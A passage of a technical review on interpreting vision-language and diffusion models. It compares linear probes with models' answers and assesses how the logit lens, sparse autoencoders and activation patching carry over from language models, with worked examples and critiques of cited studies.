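Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared probes with models' answers on yes/no questions about documents and simple graphics. The questions concerned colours and shapes ("Is the background black?"), the spelling of a word, the part of a document inside a red box, and the elements of a chart ("Is Pale Green the minimum?"). They trained four linear probes at each layer of three language models with 13 to 32 billion parameters: one on the average of the visual tokens, one on the average of the question's tokens, one on the average of all tokens, and one on the last token.

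The best probe was more accurate than the model's text answer for every model and task. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the gap ranged from 7 points for charts to 26 for document structure. Probes on the last token were usually the most accurate, often at a layer before the final one. Their accuracy rose sharply at a few depths, which were about the same for all four tasks within each model.

Probes on the visual tokens stayed close to 50%, as expected for tokens that come before the question.

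Results from the question's tokens are harder to interpret. Probes on these tokens often did well even in early layers. The tokens may already have collected information from the picture, but the wording of the question may also have revealed the answer. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only examples that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had answered wrongly. If the smaller model answered yes to every question about titles and no to every question about tables, the examples kept would be title questions with the answer "no" and table questions with the answer "yes". Yes and no answers could be balanced overall, yet a probe could answer every question without the picture. None of the four probes receives only the question, so the results don't rule this out.

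The selection also makes the text answers look worse. Models from the same family are likely to share some mistakes, so the selection tends to favor questions that are difficult for Qwen2.5-VL-32B but not necessarily for a probe.

### Path following, where the probe does worse than the model

In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a model sometimes answers correctly when a probe cannot read the right answer. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B a straight line with four coloured dots and asked for the colours in order. They then added one or two parallel lines with dots of their own.

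Linear probes received the activation at a dot on the requested line. One probe predicted that dot's own colour, and the other predicted the colour of the next dot. The first probe was almost perfectly accurate throughout Qwen3-VL's vision encoder, however many lines surrounded the dot. The table shows the results for the next dot, where guessing among the seven remaining colours would give 14% accuracy.

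| Surroundings | Qwen3-VL traces correctly (%) | Next-dot probe, encoder (%) | Next-dot probe, first language-model layer (%) | InternVL3.5 traces correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 99 |
| One line | 98 | 48.4 | 34.0 | 87 |
| Two lines | 28 | 36.6 | 25.3 | 33 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that information about the path's continuation weakens in the vision encoder. The next-dot probe showed the same trend in InternVL3.5, and encoders of different sizes from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 families did about equally well.

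This is only weak evidence that the model loses the information it needs. In the first row, where there are no other lines, Qwen3-VL names every dot correctly, although the probe finds the next colour only 57% of the time. The model must therefore get the order in a way this probe does not capture. For instance, the language model could read the position of every dot and work out the order as it writes the answer, so the activation at one dot would not need to contain the colour of the next. The probe might also improve with more data, since it has up to 512 inputs and only 960 training examples.

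A control experiment weakens the link further. When Hong and colleagues removed the two extra lines but kept their dots, the probe's accuracy in the encoder fell from 57.0% to 46.6%, slightly lower than with one complete extra line. Qwen3-VL still traced 99% of the paths correctly. The probe's accuracy therefore partly reflects interference from other colours that does not impair the model's tracing.

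The models also make different errors. With two extra lines, Qwen3-VL names the wrong first dot in 36% of cases, which accounts for half of its failures. A weaker link between one dot and the next would not explain these failures, because the model starts on the wrong line. In InternVL3.5, only about one failure in twelve begins with a wrong first dot, so losing the path is a more plausible explanation.

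In a harder test with tightly wound spirals, letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised its accuracy by 55.5 points. Reasoning in text adds no information about the picture, so the model must already have had enough visual information to trace many of the spirals it had got wrong. Most of the other models improved much less.

### When an expectation outweighs the picture

A simple way to test whether a model is answering from a learned expectation is to edit the picture so that the right answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) does this with classic optical illusions, and many models keep giving the same answer. This behavioural test can't show whether the model failed to detect the edit or detected it and still answered from memory.

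In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) combined such edits with probes. The task was to answer HAZARD if a worker on a construction site stood close enough to an excavator to be hit, and SAFE otherwise. Zhou removed the workers from each photograph and pasted one back in, once near the excavator and once far away. The two images in each of the 355 resulting pairs differ only in where the worker stands.

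Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered HAZARD for 74% of the far pictures, and InternVL3.5-8B did so for all of them. Yet a linear probe on a late layer separated near from far pictures with an AUC of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.91 in InternVL, tested on scenes held out from training. The models' own scores for HAZARD over SAFE gave AUCs of only 0.68 and 0.63.

The average scores show what goes wrong. A positive score means HAZARD.

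| Model | Worker removed | Worker far away | Worker near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.79 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.77 | 8.03 | 9.06 |

In both models, the score rises when the worker moves closer to the excavator, so the answer depends on the distance. But in Qwen, adding a worker anywhere in the scene raises the score by 1.48, while moving the worker into danger adds only 0.62. A scene with both a worker and an excavator is enough to push the average score above zero. In InternVL, an excavator and a question about danger are enough, even without a worker.

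This pattern fits a learned expectation better than missing information. Even in the quarter of far pictures where the workers were most distant, Qwen answered HAZARD 66% of the time. In 154 of its 263 false alarms, probes correctly detected both the worker and the excavator and classified the worker as far.

The object probes are less convincing than their near-perfect scores suggest, because the training pictures without a worker apparently came from a separate collection of excavator photographs. A probe could have learned to recognise the collection rather than the worker. When Zhou asked Qwen directly whether a worker was visible, it answered yes for only 62% of the edited pictures. However, missing the worker can hardly explain Qwen's false alarms, because it answered HAZARD for only 11% of the scenes without a worker.

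Zhou also intervened on Qwen's activations to test what the answer depends on. Swapping the last token's activation between the near and far pictures of a pair reversed the difference between their scores at every late layer. These activations therefore carry the difference that the answer depends on, but the swap replaces everything at that token, including the partly formed answer. Disabling the eight attention heads whose attention to the picture differed most between near and far narrowed the score difference by about 11%, mainly by lowering the scores of near pictures. It did not reduce the false alarms.

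One intervention corrected some of the wrong answers. Zhou pushed the last token's activation away from HAZARD, but only when the relation probe classified the worker as far away. With 78% of real hazards still detected, Qwen correctly cleared 58% of the pictures where the worker was far away, compared with 36% when Zhou only raised the score required for HAZARD. The relation in the activations can therefore improve the decision, but here a probe trained on labelled examples had to extract it.

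The result also does not extend to ordinary photographs. Zhou tested the same probe on 140 unedited pictures of a worker and an excavator, half of which human annotators had marked as dangerous. Its AUC was 0.52, no better than guessing. The probe had learned what "near" means for a single pasted worker at a certain distance in the image, which may differ from how people judge the excavator's reach. Qwen's own score was almost as poor, at 0.56. It therefore remains unclear whether the model encodes the danger in real photographs at all.

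### Conflict and reliability

*Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* finds that a linear probe on the middle layers of LLaVA-OV-7B can detect when the picture and the text contradict each other. Detecting the conflict and resolving it are linked to different attention patterns, which diverge at different stages of the network. A model could therefore contain information about a contradiction and still follow the wrong source. Attention patterns alone can't establish the study's proposal that two separate mechanisms are responsible.

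A probe on a model's activations can also predict whether its answer will be correct. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, compared predictors of correctness on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Probes on the activations reached an AUC above 0.95 in the best cases. Agreement between repeated answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness. The number of clusters in the attention map and how widely the attention was spread had almost no correlation with it (0.001 and −0.012), so a model was no more likely to be right when it focused sharply on one part of the picture.

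This comparison is uneven in the same way as the early comparisons in motion generators, because the probes were trained on labelled answers while the attention measures are fixed formulas. A trained readout of the full attention maps would be a better baseline. A reliability probe may also work partly by recognising which kinds of question are easy, so it should be tested on whether it can separate right from wrong answers to the same question about different pictures.

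Where a model attends may matter more than how sharply it attends. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, find that deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the picture even when the answer is wrong. Using a mask to highlight that part improved accuracy in several model families without any training. Since this method uses no labelled answers, the improvement is good evidence that the models had underused information in the picture. It doesn't show that they had already extracted the right answer, because masking also removes distractions.

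### What happens when the picture is only described

The gap disappears in a different way when a VLM has to imagine a picture from text. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order. The models had to count each kind of shape from either the program or the finished picture. The program fully specifies the picture, but a model given only the program must work out angles from the coordinates to tell the shapes apart.

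Singh and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral with the text-only language models they were built from. The VLMs did well when given the picture, but when given the program instead, they did about as badly as the text-only models. Three worked examples and written reasoning hardly helped. Training on pictures had therefore not taught the language model to visualise what it reads, at least for this task.

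Linear probes that predicted the number of rectangles from the average activation in each layer also did about equally well on the VLMs and their text-only counterparts. A second kind of probe was used to match each program's activation with the corresponding picture's representation in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. The VLMs had no clear advantage on this test, or when it was repeated with ordinary photographs and captions.

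All these probes scored above chance, but this is only weak evidence that the models form some kind of image, because a probe can improve its score by exploiting the form of the program. For example, every shape has four sides, so a program with eight lines contains two shapes, and the number of rectangles can only be 0, 1 or 2. Singh and colleagues therefore retrained the probes on a language model with random weights. Probes on the trained models scored clearly higher, so they detect something that training produced. The comparison with the text-only models shows that this came from training on text, with little or no contribution from pictures.

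This design also avoids the problem of labels. Both members of each pair get the same probe and labelled examples, so whatever the probe learns from those examples should help both about equally.

Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of the VLM, given only the program, to reproduce the activations that the original produces when given both the program and the picture. The copy was substantially better than the original at counting shapes from text, even for drawings more complex than those used in training, although its training never included the correct counts. The VLM's design therefore did not prevent it from counting better.

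### Giving the output the same labels

A supervised probe usually has a large advantage over the model's answer. Kawasaki and colleagues trained most of their probes on 100,000 labelled examples, while the model received only a question and an instruction to answer with 1 or 0. Suppose a model's score for "yes" is 3 and 4 on two pictures where "yes" is right, and 1 and 2 on two where it is wrong. If the model says yes whenever the score is above 0, it says yes to all four and gets two right. A probe can learn from labelled examples to set the threshold at 2.5 and get all four right using the same scores.

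A fairer test tunes the model's answers using the same labelled examples as the probe, ideally without changing the model's weights, since training a probe doesn't change them either. If the answers then become as accurate as the probe, the original gap mostly reflected how well each readout was fitted to the task. If they are still less accurate after thorough tuning, that strengthens the case that the model can't use what the probe reads.

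The simplest version adjusts only the threshold. In Zhou's experiments with Qwen, the average of the accuracies on near and far pictures was 54% for the model's own answers and 75% for the relation probe. The best possible threshold raised the model's figure to 65%, closing about half the gap. This result is slightly optimistic because the threshold was chosen using the test pictures and their labels.

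Fu and colleagues also trained a set of vectors placed before the prompt, which improved the answers somewhat but did not solve the problem. The remaining errors are therefore harder to attribute to unclear instructions or a lack of examples.

Kawasaki and colleagues come closest to a full comparison because they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the probing tasks. They tried ten training schemes, which trained either all or only some of the language model's layers. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

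| Task | Original answer | Best probe on the original model | Answer after training all layers | Best answer from any scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 95.6 |
| Spelling | 54.4 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 74.7 |
| Document structure | 66.5 | 92.9 | 83.4 | 88.3 |
| Charts | 63.3 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 70.3 |

Training all layers closes almost all of the original gap for colours and shapes, and 45 to 64% of it for the other tasks. With the best training scheme, the answers also match the original probe on charts. Much of what first looked like unexpressed knowledge may therefore have come from the probe's training examples.

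Kawasaki and colleagues instead emphasise that a gap remains in every case. They compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of new probes trained on the same model. On spelling, for example, the new probes reach 84.4%. These probes benefit from labels twice, through the fine-tuning and through their own training.

The remaining gap may also be due to too little fine-tuning. When Kawasaki and colleagues trained only the top 20 layers and the output layer, the answers barely changed on any task, even though probes could read the right answer from the last token with high accuracy. These layers could in principle learn to pass that answer to the output, but they received only about 490 updates (ten passes over 100,000 examples in batches of 2,048), at a thousandth of the probes' learning rate. Training the output until its accuracy stops improving, and comparing it with a probe on the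 question alone, would show how much of the gap is real.

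## Which other tools carry over from language models, and what has to change?

A trained probe can find only the properties in its labels, and part of its score may come from learning those labels. Language model researchers also use three tools that need no labelled training set. The logit lens translates an activation into words, a sparse autoencoder splits it into features, and activation patching tests whether the activation affects the output. Other models may lack what these tools rely on: a vocabulary for the logit lens, features that people can name from text for the sparse autoencoder, and inputs in which one word can replace another for activation patching.

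### The logit lens

A language model's output layer multiplies the last activation by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. This gives every word a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer's activation hˡ:

p = softmax(W_U · hˡ).

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with the rows (2, 0) for "dog", (0, 2) for "grass" and (−1, −1) for "year". An early activation of (0.2, 0.3) gives logits of 0.4, 0.6 and −0.5, so "grass" is the most likely word, with a probability of 0.46. A later activation of (2, 0.5) gives logits of 4, 1 and −2.5, which makes "dog" the most likely at 0.95.

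The calculation often gives sensible words because a transformer layer adds to the activation it receives:

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ,

where aˡ is the contribution of attention and fˡ that of a small feed-forward network. An intermediate activation is therefore a partial sum of the final one. Language-model training pushes the full sum towards the next word, and the partial sum often points in a similar direction.

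There is less reason to expect this of visual tokens, because LLaVA was never trained to predict a word at their positions. But Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the lens works on LLaVA-1.5. In late layers, the highest-scoring word at a visual token often described that patch of the picture. The words included "pattern" and the first part of "diamond" on a patterned sweater, and "look" on a child's face. Some patches gave Chinese or Korean words for "year" and "month".

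These are selected examples, and Neo and colleagues don't report how often the top word fits the patch. The lens can also produce words that don't come from the patch. In a picture of apples, some background tokens gave numbers that seemed to count the apples. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens with an average token at the language model's input, the description hardly changed and some of the numbers remained. The language model itself had probably produced those numbers from other tokens.

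Neo and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to find where information about an object enters the language model. They chose pictures with a small object that the model named correctly but could not identify when noise covered it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after they replaced different groups of visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5.

| Tokens replaced | Describing the picture | "Is there a …?" | Open questions |
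|---|---|---|---|
| The object's patches and their neighbours (33 on average) | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| The 40 tokens that a gradient method ranks highest | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| 40 random tokens | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Background tokens with unusually large values (3 on average) | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the information about an object therefore enters at the object's own position, though the vision encoder probably spreads some of it across the picture. Covering the object with noise removed the information completely, but replacing only the tokens at and around the object left about half of the yes/no answers unchanged.

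Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* that the lens can read only activations that are already in the output layer's format, a format they usually reach late in the model. An early layer may encode a dog along a direction unrelated to the output row for "dog". *Line of Sight* gives independent evidence of this, since directions taken from the output weights worked no better than random ones at the layers where LLaVA-Next's visual tokens matter most. A meaningless word from an early layer therefore doesn't show that the information is absent, and a trained probe may still find it.

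The review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* describes two further uses of the lens. Huo and colleagues measured how evenly it spreads probability over words. The spread was wide in the first layers, narrowed sharply in the middle ones and widened slightly at the end. Jiang and colleagues used the lens to locate objects in an image and then edited the activations, which made the model mention fewer objects that were not in the picture.

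### What a pose generator offers instead of words

The output layer of a pose generator such as MDM produces poses instead of word scores. Applying this layer to an earlier activation would give a pose, from which a program could compute the height of a foot. But training never required the earlier layers to store poses in the format that the output layer reads, so the pose could be meaningless for the same reason that a word decoded from an early layer of LLaVA could be.

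MDM's estimate of the clean motion is a safer counterpart because training rewards its accuracy at every noise level. Researchers therefore don't have to assume that an intermediate state is readable. The estimate shows how the motion develops over the denoising steps, but not what each layer contributes within a step.

A diffusion model's estimate also represents uncertainty differently. If a language model has narrowed the next word to "left" or "right", the lens can give each a probability of 0.5. A diffusion model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a foot is equally likely to land 10 cm to the left or right, the best estimate is the midpoint, where the foot will never land. An early estimate can therefore show an unlikely pose even when the model has narrowed the outcome to two plausible ones. This is another reason to compare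 activations with a trained readout of the estimate as well as with values computed directly from it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In its simplest form, the encoder computes a list of feature strengths z from the activation x:

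z = max(0, W_enc · x + b_enc).

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

so it rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, at a penalty of 7λ. It also equals 5 times the third alone, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

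The method assumes that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. The researcher must still work out what each feature means, usually by collecting the inputs that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. This is harder with pictures. In an example from Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, a feature that responds to pictures of dogs might stand for dogs in general, a breed or something the dogs are doing.

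Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested sparse autoencoders on image encoders, a VLM and image generators. For the encoders, they trained autoencoders on the vector that summarises a whole picture. They then trained two linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, one using the original vector and the other using the sparse features, and tested both on other kinds of picture. Each cell gives the per cent accuracy from the original vector, then from the features.

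| Test pictures | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 / 83.8 | 79.7 / 81.9 | 80.1 / 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 / 75.5 | 70.2 / 72.5 | 68.6 / 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 / 63.4 | 53.5 / 53.8 | 28.8 / 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 / 61.8 | 42.1 / 39.6 | 5.0 / 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 / 66.3 | 57.5 / 55.8 | 27.3 / 23.2 |

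These results suggest that sparse features keep most of the information needed to recognise objects. Olson and colleagues present them as evidence that sparse features generalise better, but the features do better in only 7 of the 15 comparisons, and on DINOv2 they lose 9 points on artistic pictures.

They also tested whether features match natural groups of classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments. A feature passed if it responded to every ImageNet class in such a group and to no others, or if it responded to only one class. In DINOv2, 479 features passed, compared with 6 random directions and none of the encoder's original numbers. So sparse autoencoders find meaningful groups that are hard to find otherwise, but the 479 features are only about one in a thousand of the 491,520 across all layers.

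The evidence for the other models is weaker. For Stable Diffusion, Olson and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the component that encodes the prompt, so its features describe the text rather than the developing image. For LLaVA-1.5, they found that a picture of a clock and the question "What is a clock?" activate many of the same features. However, they recorded the picture's features while the model was writing its description, so both sets of activations may reflect text about clocks rather than the visual tokens.

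### Reading visual tokens with a dictionary made for text

Training and labelling a new dictionary takes a lot of computation. Kravets and colleagues estimate that relabelling the existing text dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B would take about half a million requests to a language model. Reusing a dictionary avoids this work, but it is only possible if visual tokens activate the same features as words.

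Venhoff and colleagues tested this by connecting a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B with a trained linear projector. The language model was unchanged, so its existing text dictionaries still fitted it. At each layer, they measured how accurately the dictionary rebuilt the visual tokens and how many features this took. They also took the three strongest features for each picture and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels matched something in the picture.

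All three measures improved sharply towards layer 18 of 26. Before that, the text dictionary rebuilt visual tokens poorly and its labels rarely fitted the picture. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual information reaches the language model's own features only in the middle to late layers. They don't report how often the labels would match an unrelated picture, so it's hard to judge how high the match rate is. The rise across layers is more informative, especially since the other two measures change at the same depth.

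Kravets and colleagues found the same delay in two Gemma models but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the text dictionary did not fit the visual tokens well at any layer. The two families have separately trained dictionaries, so the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the language models. Either way, a VLM can use visual tokens that a text dictionary describes badly.

Their method, VISTA, changes the model to fit the dictionary. It trains the projector with the usual loss on the answer plus a second term,

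L_SAE = average over chosen layers of ‖SAEₗ(vˡ) − vˡ‖²,

where vˡ is a visual token at layer l and SAEₗ(vˡ) is the text dictionary's reconstruction of it. The language model, the vision encoder and the dictionary all stay frozen. With this term, the dictionary rebuilds visual tokens well from the first layer onwards, in LLaMA as well as in Gemma. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the share of layers at which a top feature's label matched the picture rose about threefold.

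VISTA trains directly for better reconstruction, so that improvement is unsurprising. The better match is stronger evidence because the added term doesn't reward the correct label. A projector could have satisfied that term by mapping images of dogs to unrelated features, such as those for legal contracts, though the loss on the answer would have discouraged this.

Kravets and colleagues also intervened on the patches that show an object. They subtracted the feature for that object or added the feature for another one, then had a language model score the new description from 0 to 2. With DINOv2 as the encoder, VISTA scored 1.43 for removing objects and 1.46 for replacing them, while a model trained without the extra term scored 0.22 and 0.06. But removal had side effects. When the researchers subtracted the feature for a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there.

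VISTA trains a new projector to make the visual tokens readable, so it does not explain how an existing VLM works. The new projector can also affect performance. LLaMA improved on most benchmarks, the smaller Gemma model generally became slightly worse, and the larger Gemma model's results depended on the encoder.

How often a feature can be traced to a place in the picture depends on the encoder. For features that name an object, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the most strongly activated visual token lay inside that object's bounding box. With Gemma-2-2B, it did in 93% of cases for DINOv2 and 70% for I-JEPA, both trained without captions, but in only 20% for CLIP.

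The CLIP result need not contradict Neo and colleagues' finding that LLaVA, which also uses CLIP, depends mainly on the tokens at the object's position. The CLIP test looks at where a feature is strongest, while Neo and colleagues measured the effect of removing tokens. If ten tokens on a cat each activate the "cat" feature at strength 3 and one background token activates it at 4, the strongest token is in the wrong place, but removing the ten would do more damage. The language model matters too, since CLIP's localisation improved with the larger Gemma.

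### Features shared by pictures and text

A dictionary trained on visual and text tokens together can show directly which features respond to both. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examines the first 5,000 features of such a dictionary, trained on a late layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger VLM described each feature twice, once from the images that activated it most and once from the texts that did. A feature counted as multimodal if its two descriptions were similar enough.

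The study found 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features, but the multimodal count depends heavily on the definition. Of the only 249 features with both kinds of description, 223 counted as multimodal at a similarity threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. The results show that shared features exist at this layer, but not how common they are. *Line of Sight* found that the share of such features grows with depth, so a count from one layer also doesn't represent the whole model.

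An ordinary autoencoder treats each patch separately, so a single feature can cover parts of unrelated objects, such as a bench and some of the grass around it. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) tried to prevent this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first grouped patches that lie close together and attend to one another, then penalized features that spread over several groups and the number of features active in each group.

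The spreading penalty takes the square root of the number of patches a feature covers in each group, adds these up over the groups, and squares the sum. A feature active on four patches in one group gets a penalty of (√4)² = 4. A feature active on two patches in each of two groups gets a penalty of (√2 + √2)² = 8, so training favours features that stay within one region.

At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's patches and the best-matching group rose from 0.516 to 0.594. This measure uses the same kind of grouping as the training penalty, so the increase mainly confirms that the penalty worked. The share of features whose visual and textual descriptions agreed is a more independent test, because the penalties apply only to visual tokens. That share rose by 4.3% at layer 5, which is modest evidence that tidier visual features are also easier to match with words.

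### Diffusion adds another axis

A language model produces one activation per token at each layer. A diffusion model runs each layer again at every denoising step, so each position has a series of activations. A single dictionary trained on the full series can track a feature across steps, which separate dictionaries for each step can't do, but most of what it has to reconstruct is information carried over from earlier steps.

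Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove the predictable part first. For each pair of neighbouring steps, they fit a linear prediction of the later activation from the earlier one and keep only the error:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ · aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The autoencoder receives the first activation followed by all the errors, a₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Suppose something enters the image at step 3 of steps 0 to 5 and stays there, giving the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. If each prediction is the previous value, the new series is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A feature now needs to describe only the step of the change. Adding the predictions back recovers the original series, so the new series keeps all the information.

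They tested the method on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using six of its 50 steps. To create changes at known times, they switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They then identified when the five features whose activity had changed most usually act.

| Measure | Autoencoder on the errors | Autoencoder on the original series |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in the activations | 0.47 | 0.58 |
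| Variance explained in the errors | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Features that act mainly at one transition between steps | 64% | 4% |
| Prompt switches dated correctly (chance is 25%) | 60% | 25% |

The method thus trades some accuracy in describing what is present at each step for a much clearer record of when something changed. Separate dictionaries for each step did better on one version of the dating task. A classifier that used all their features found the right step 63% of the time, compared with 45% for the new method. With only five features each, the two approaches were about equally accurate.

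Yeung and colleagues also used the features to steer image generation, and the new method did about as well as the other designs. They still consider the meaning and causal role of individual features open questions. The features explain less than a third of the variance in the errors, so they leave much of what changes between steps undescribed.

In a motion model, the method could follow one frame's token through denoising. Time in the movement and time in generation would be separate axes, so a feature might describe a foot leaving the floor at frame 40 and first appear at denoising step 15. Yeung and colleagues trained on 3.2 million such series. Matching that number with 120-frame motions would take about 27,000 generated motions, and more might be needed because neighbouring frames are so similar.

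### Checking features against known physics

All these studies rely on people or other models to decide what a feature means, but physics can provide a more objective check. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Walrus, a model that predicts how fluids and other continuous materials move. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds.

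The dictionary had more than 20,000 features, too many to inspect one by one, so Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked them using enstrophy, a standard measure of how strongly a fluid swirls. Some groups of features played similar roles in different versions of the flow, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond cleanly to the way physicists usually divide such a flow into parts. They also found that Walrus sometimes makes structures too diffuse or too concentrated, and linked some of these errors to changes in which features were active.

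The result may be mixed because Walrus predicts the flow without using the standard quantities, or because it combines them across layers that the autoencoder did not cover. The autoencoder may also have split one physical quantity into many features. Ranking by enstrophy can also miss features that matter for other aspects of the flow.

The image and language studies above have no comparable check, but a study of human motion could have one. A researcher could compute balance, foot contact and fall rate from the joints, then test whether any feature varies with one of them, both within a prompt and between prompts. None of the autoencoder studies described here used a human pose model, so it is an open question whether such a model's activations would split into features as recognisable as "whale" or "woodwind instrument".

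### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one that leads to a different answer, and saves the activations from both runs. They then run the model again on the corrupted input, replace one activation with its clean counterpart, and measure how much of the original answer returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

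Suppose the "cat" score minus the "dog" score is 4 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one. If a patch raises the difference to 1, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* distinguishes this procedure, called denoising, from noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the answer, while noising tests whether the activation is necessary for it. The results can differ, for example, when two layers each hold a copy of the answer, because corrupting one may change nothing while restoring either could be enough.

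The corrupted input is easy to construct in text. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes the fact in question but keeps the grammar and, if both names are single tokens, the position of every other word. Images are harder to edit so cleanly, because an object covers several patches and the vision encoder mixes them with the rest of the image, so even a local change alters many visual tokens.

Early studies therefore added random noise. Palit and colleagues did this with BLIP, an older VLM, and found that image information affected the answer mainly in layer 11 of the question encoder and layers 9 to 11 of the answer decoder. But noise pushes the model's activations outside their normal range, so a patch may restore the answer by repairing general damage, without carrying the information of interest. Noise also doesn't correspond to a specific alternative answer, so there is no natural "dog"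 score to compare with the "cat" score.

Golovanevsky and colleagues introduced NOTICE in 2024 to solve this problem with semantic image pairs. The two images in each pair look natural and differ in one concept, such as a cat in place of a dog, which makes the comparison close to swapping a word. Zhou's images of a worker near an excavator and far from it follow the same principle, but differ in a spatial relation.

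According to the review, Golovanevsky and colleagues used the pairs to sort attention heads by what they respond to. Both BLIP and LLaVA have "universal" heads that help combine images and text. LLaVA has no text-only heads, and BLIP has no image-only heads. BLIP processes images through cross-attention, a separate operation that connects text tokens to image features. The review lists three functions for cross-attention heads: detecting objects, suppressing objects and suppressing outliers.

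A semantic pair isolates the intended change only if the edit alters nothing else. If the new animal is larger or casts a different shadow, the patch transfers those differences too.

The choice of intervention can also change the conclusion. Basu and colleagues patched activations in LLaVA and proposed that the model summarises the picture in the last visual tokens. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the earlier visual tokens to the last row of visual tokens, and accuracy did not change. When they blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last text token, accuracy fell to 82% of its original value for layers 15 to 24 and to 67% for all layers. Basu and colleagues asked for facts related to the picture and Neo and colleagues only for objects in it, so the model may use different routes for the two tasks. Since the model kept 67% of its accuracy with all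 layers blocked, much of the information must reach the answer indirectly, probably through the question's tokens.

Patching a diffusion model would also require choosing how to control the noise, which denoising step to patch, and when to measure the effect. A researcher could generate two motions from the prompts "a person jumps" and "a person walks", using the same starting noise and the same random noise at every later step. Copying one layer's activation from one run to the other at step 10 would change the clean estimate at that step, but the remaining 40 steps could amplify the change or undo it. Measuring the change in both the step 10 estimate and the finished motion would show which happened.

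The table sets out what each tool needs and how far researchers have adapted it.

| Tool | What it assumes | Adaptation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on visual tokens | Activations are in the format of the output layer | Read late layers only | Selected examples from Neo and colleagues |
| Logit lens on a pose generator | The output is a choice among words | Read the clean estimate at each denoising step | Ghorbani's comparisons on MDM and MotionDiffuse |
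| Text dictionary on visual tokens | Pictures and words use the same features | Train the projector to fit the dictionary | More matching labels and successful edits in Kravets and colleagues, but in a modified model |
| Sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model | One activation per position and layer | Train on what each step adds to the last | Better dating of prompt changes in Yeung and colleagues |
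| Sparse autoencoder on a physical model | People can recognise what a feature means | Rank features by a physical quantity | Only intermittent agreement with known physics in Rosenfeld and Sonnewald |
| Activation patching | One part of the input can change while the rest stays natural | Use pairs of pictures that differ in one concept | NOTICE on BLIP and LLaVA |

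## Can the directions that probes find be used to change what a model does?

Steering moves a model's activations along a chosen direction, by any amount. If a probe has found a direction for speed, pushing activations along it while the model runs should make the motion in the output faster, as long as later layers respond to that direction. Activation patching is more limited because it copies in an activation from another run, so it can only reproduce states that some input has already produced.

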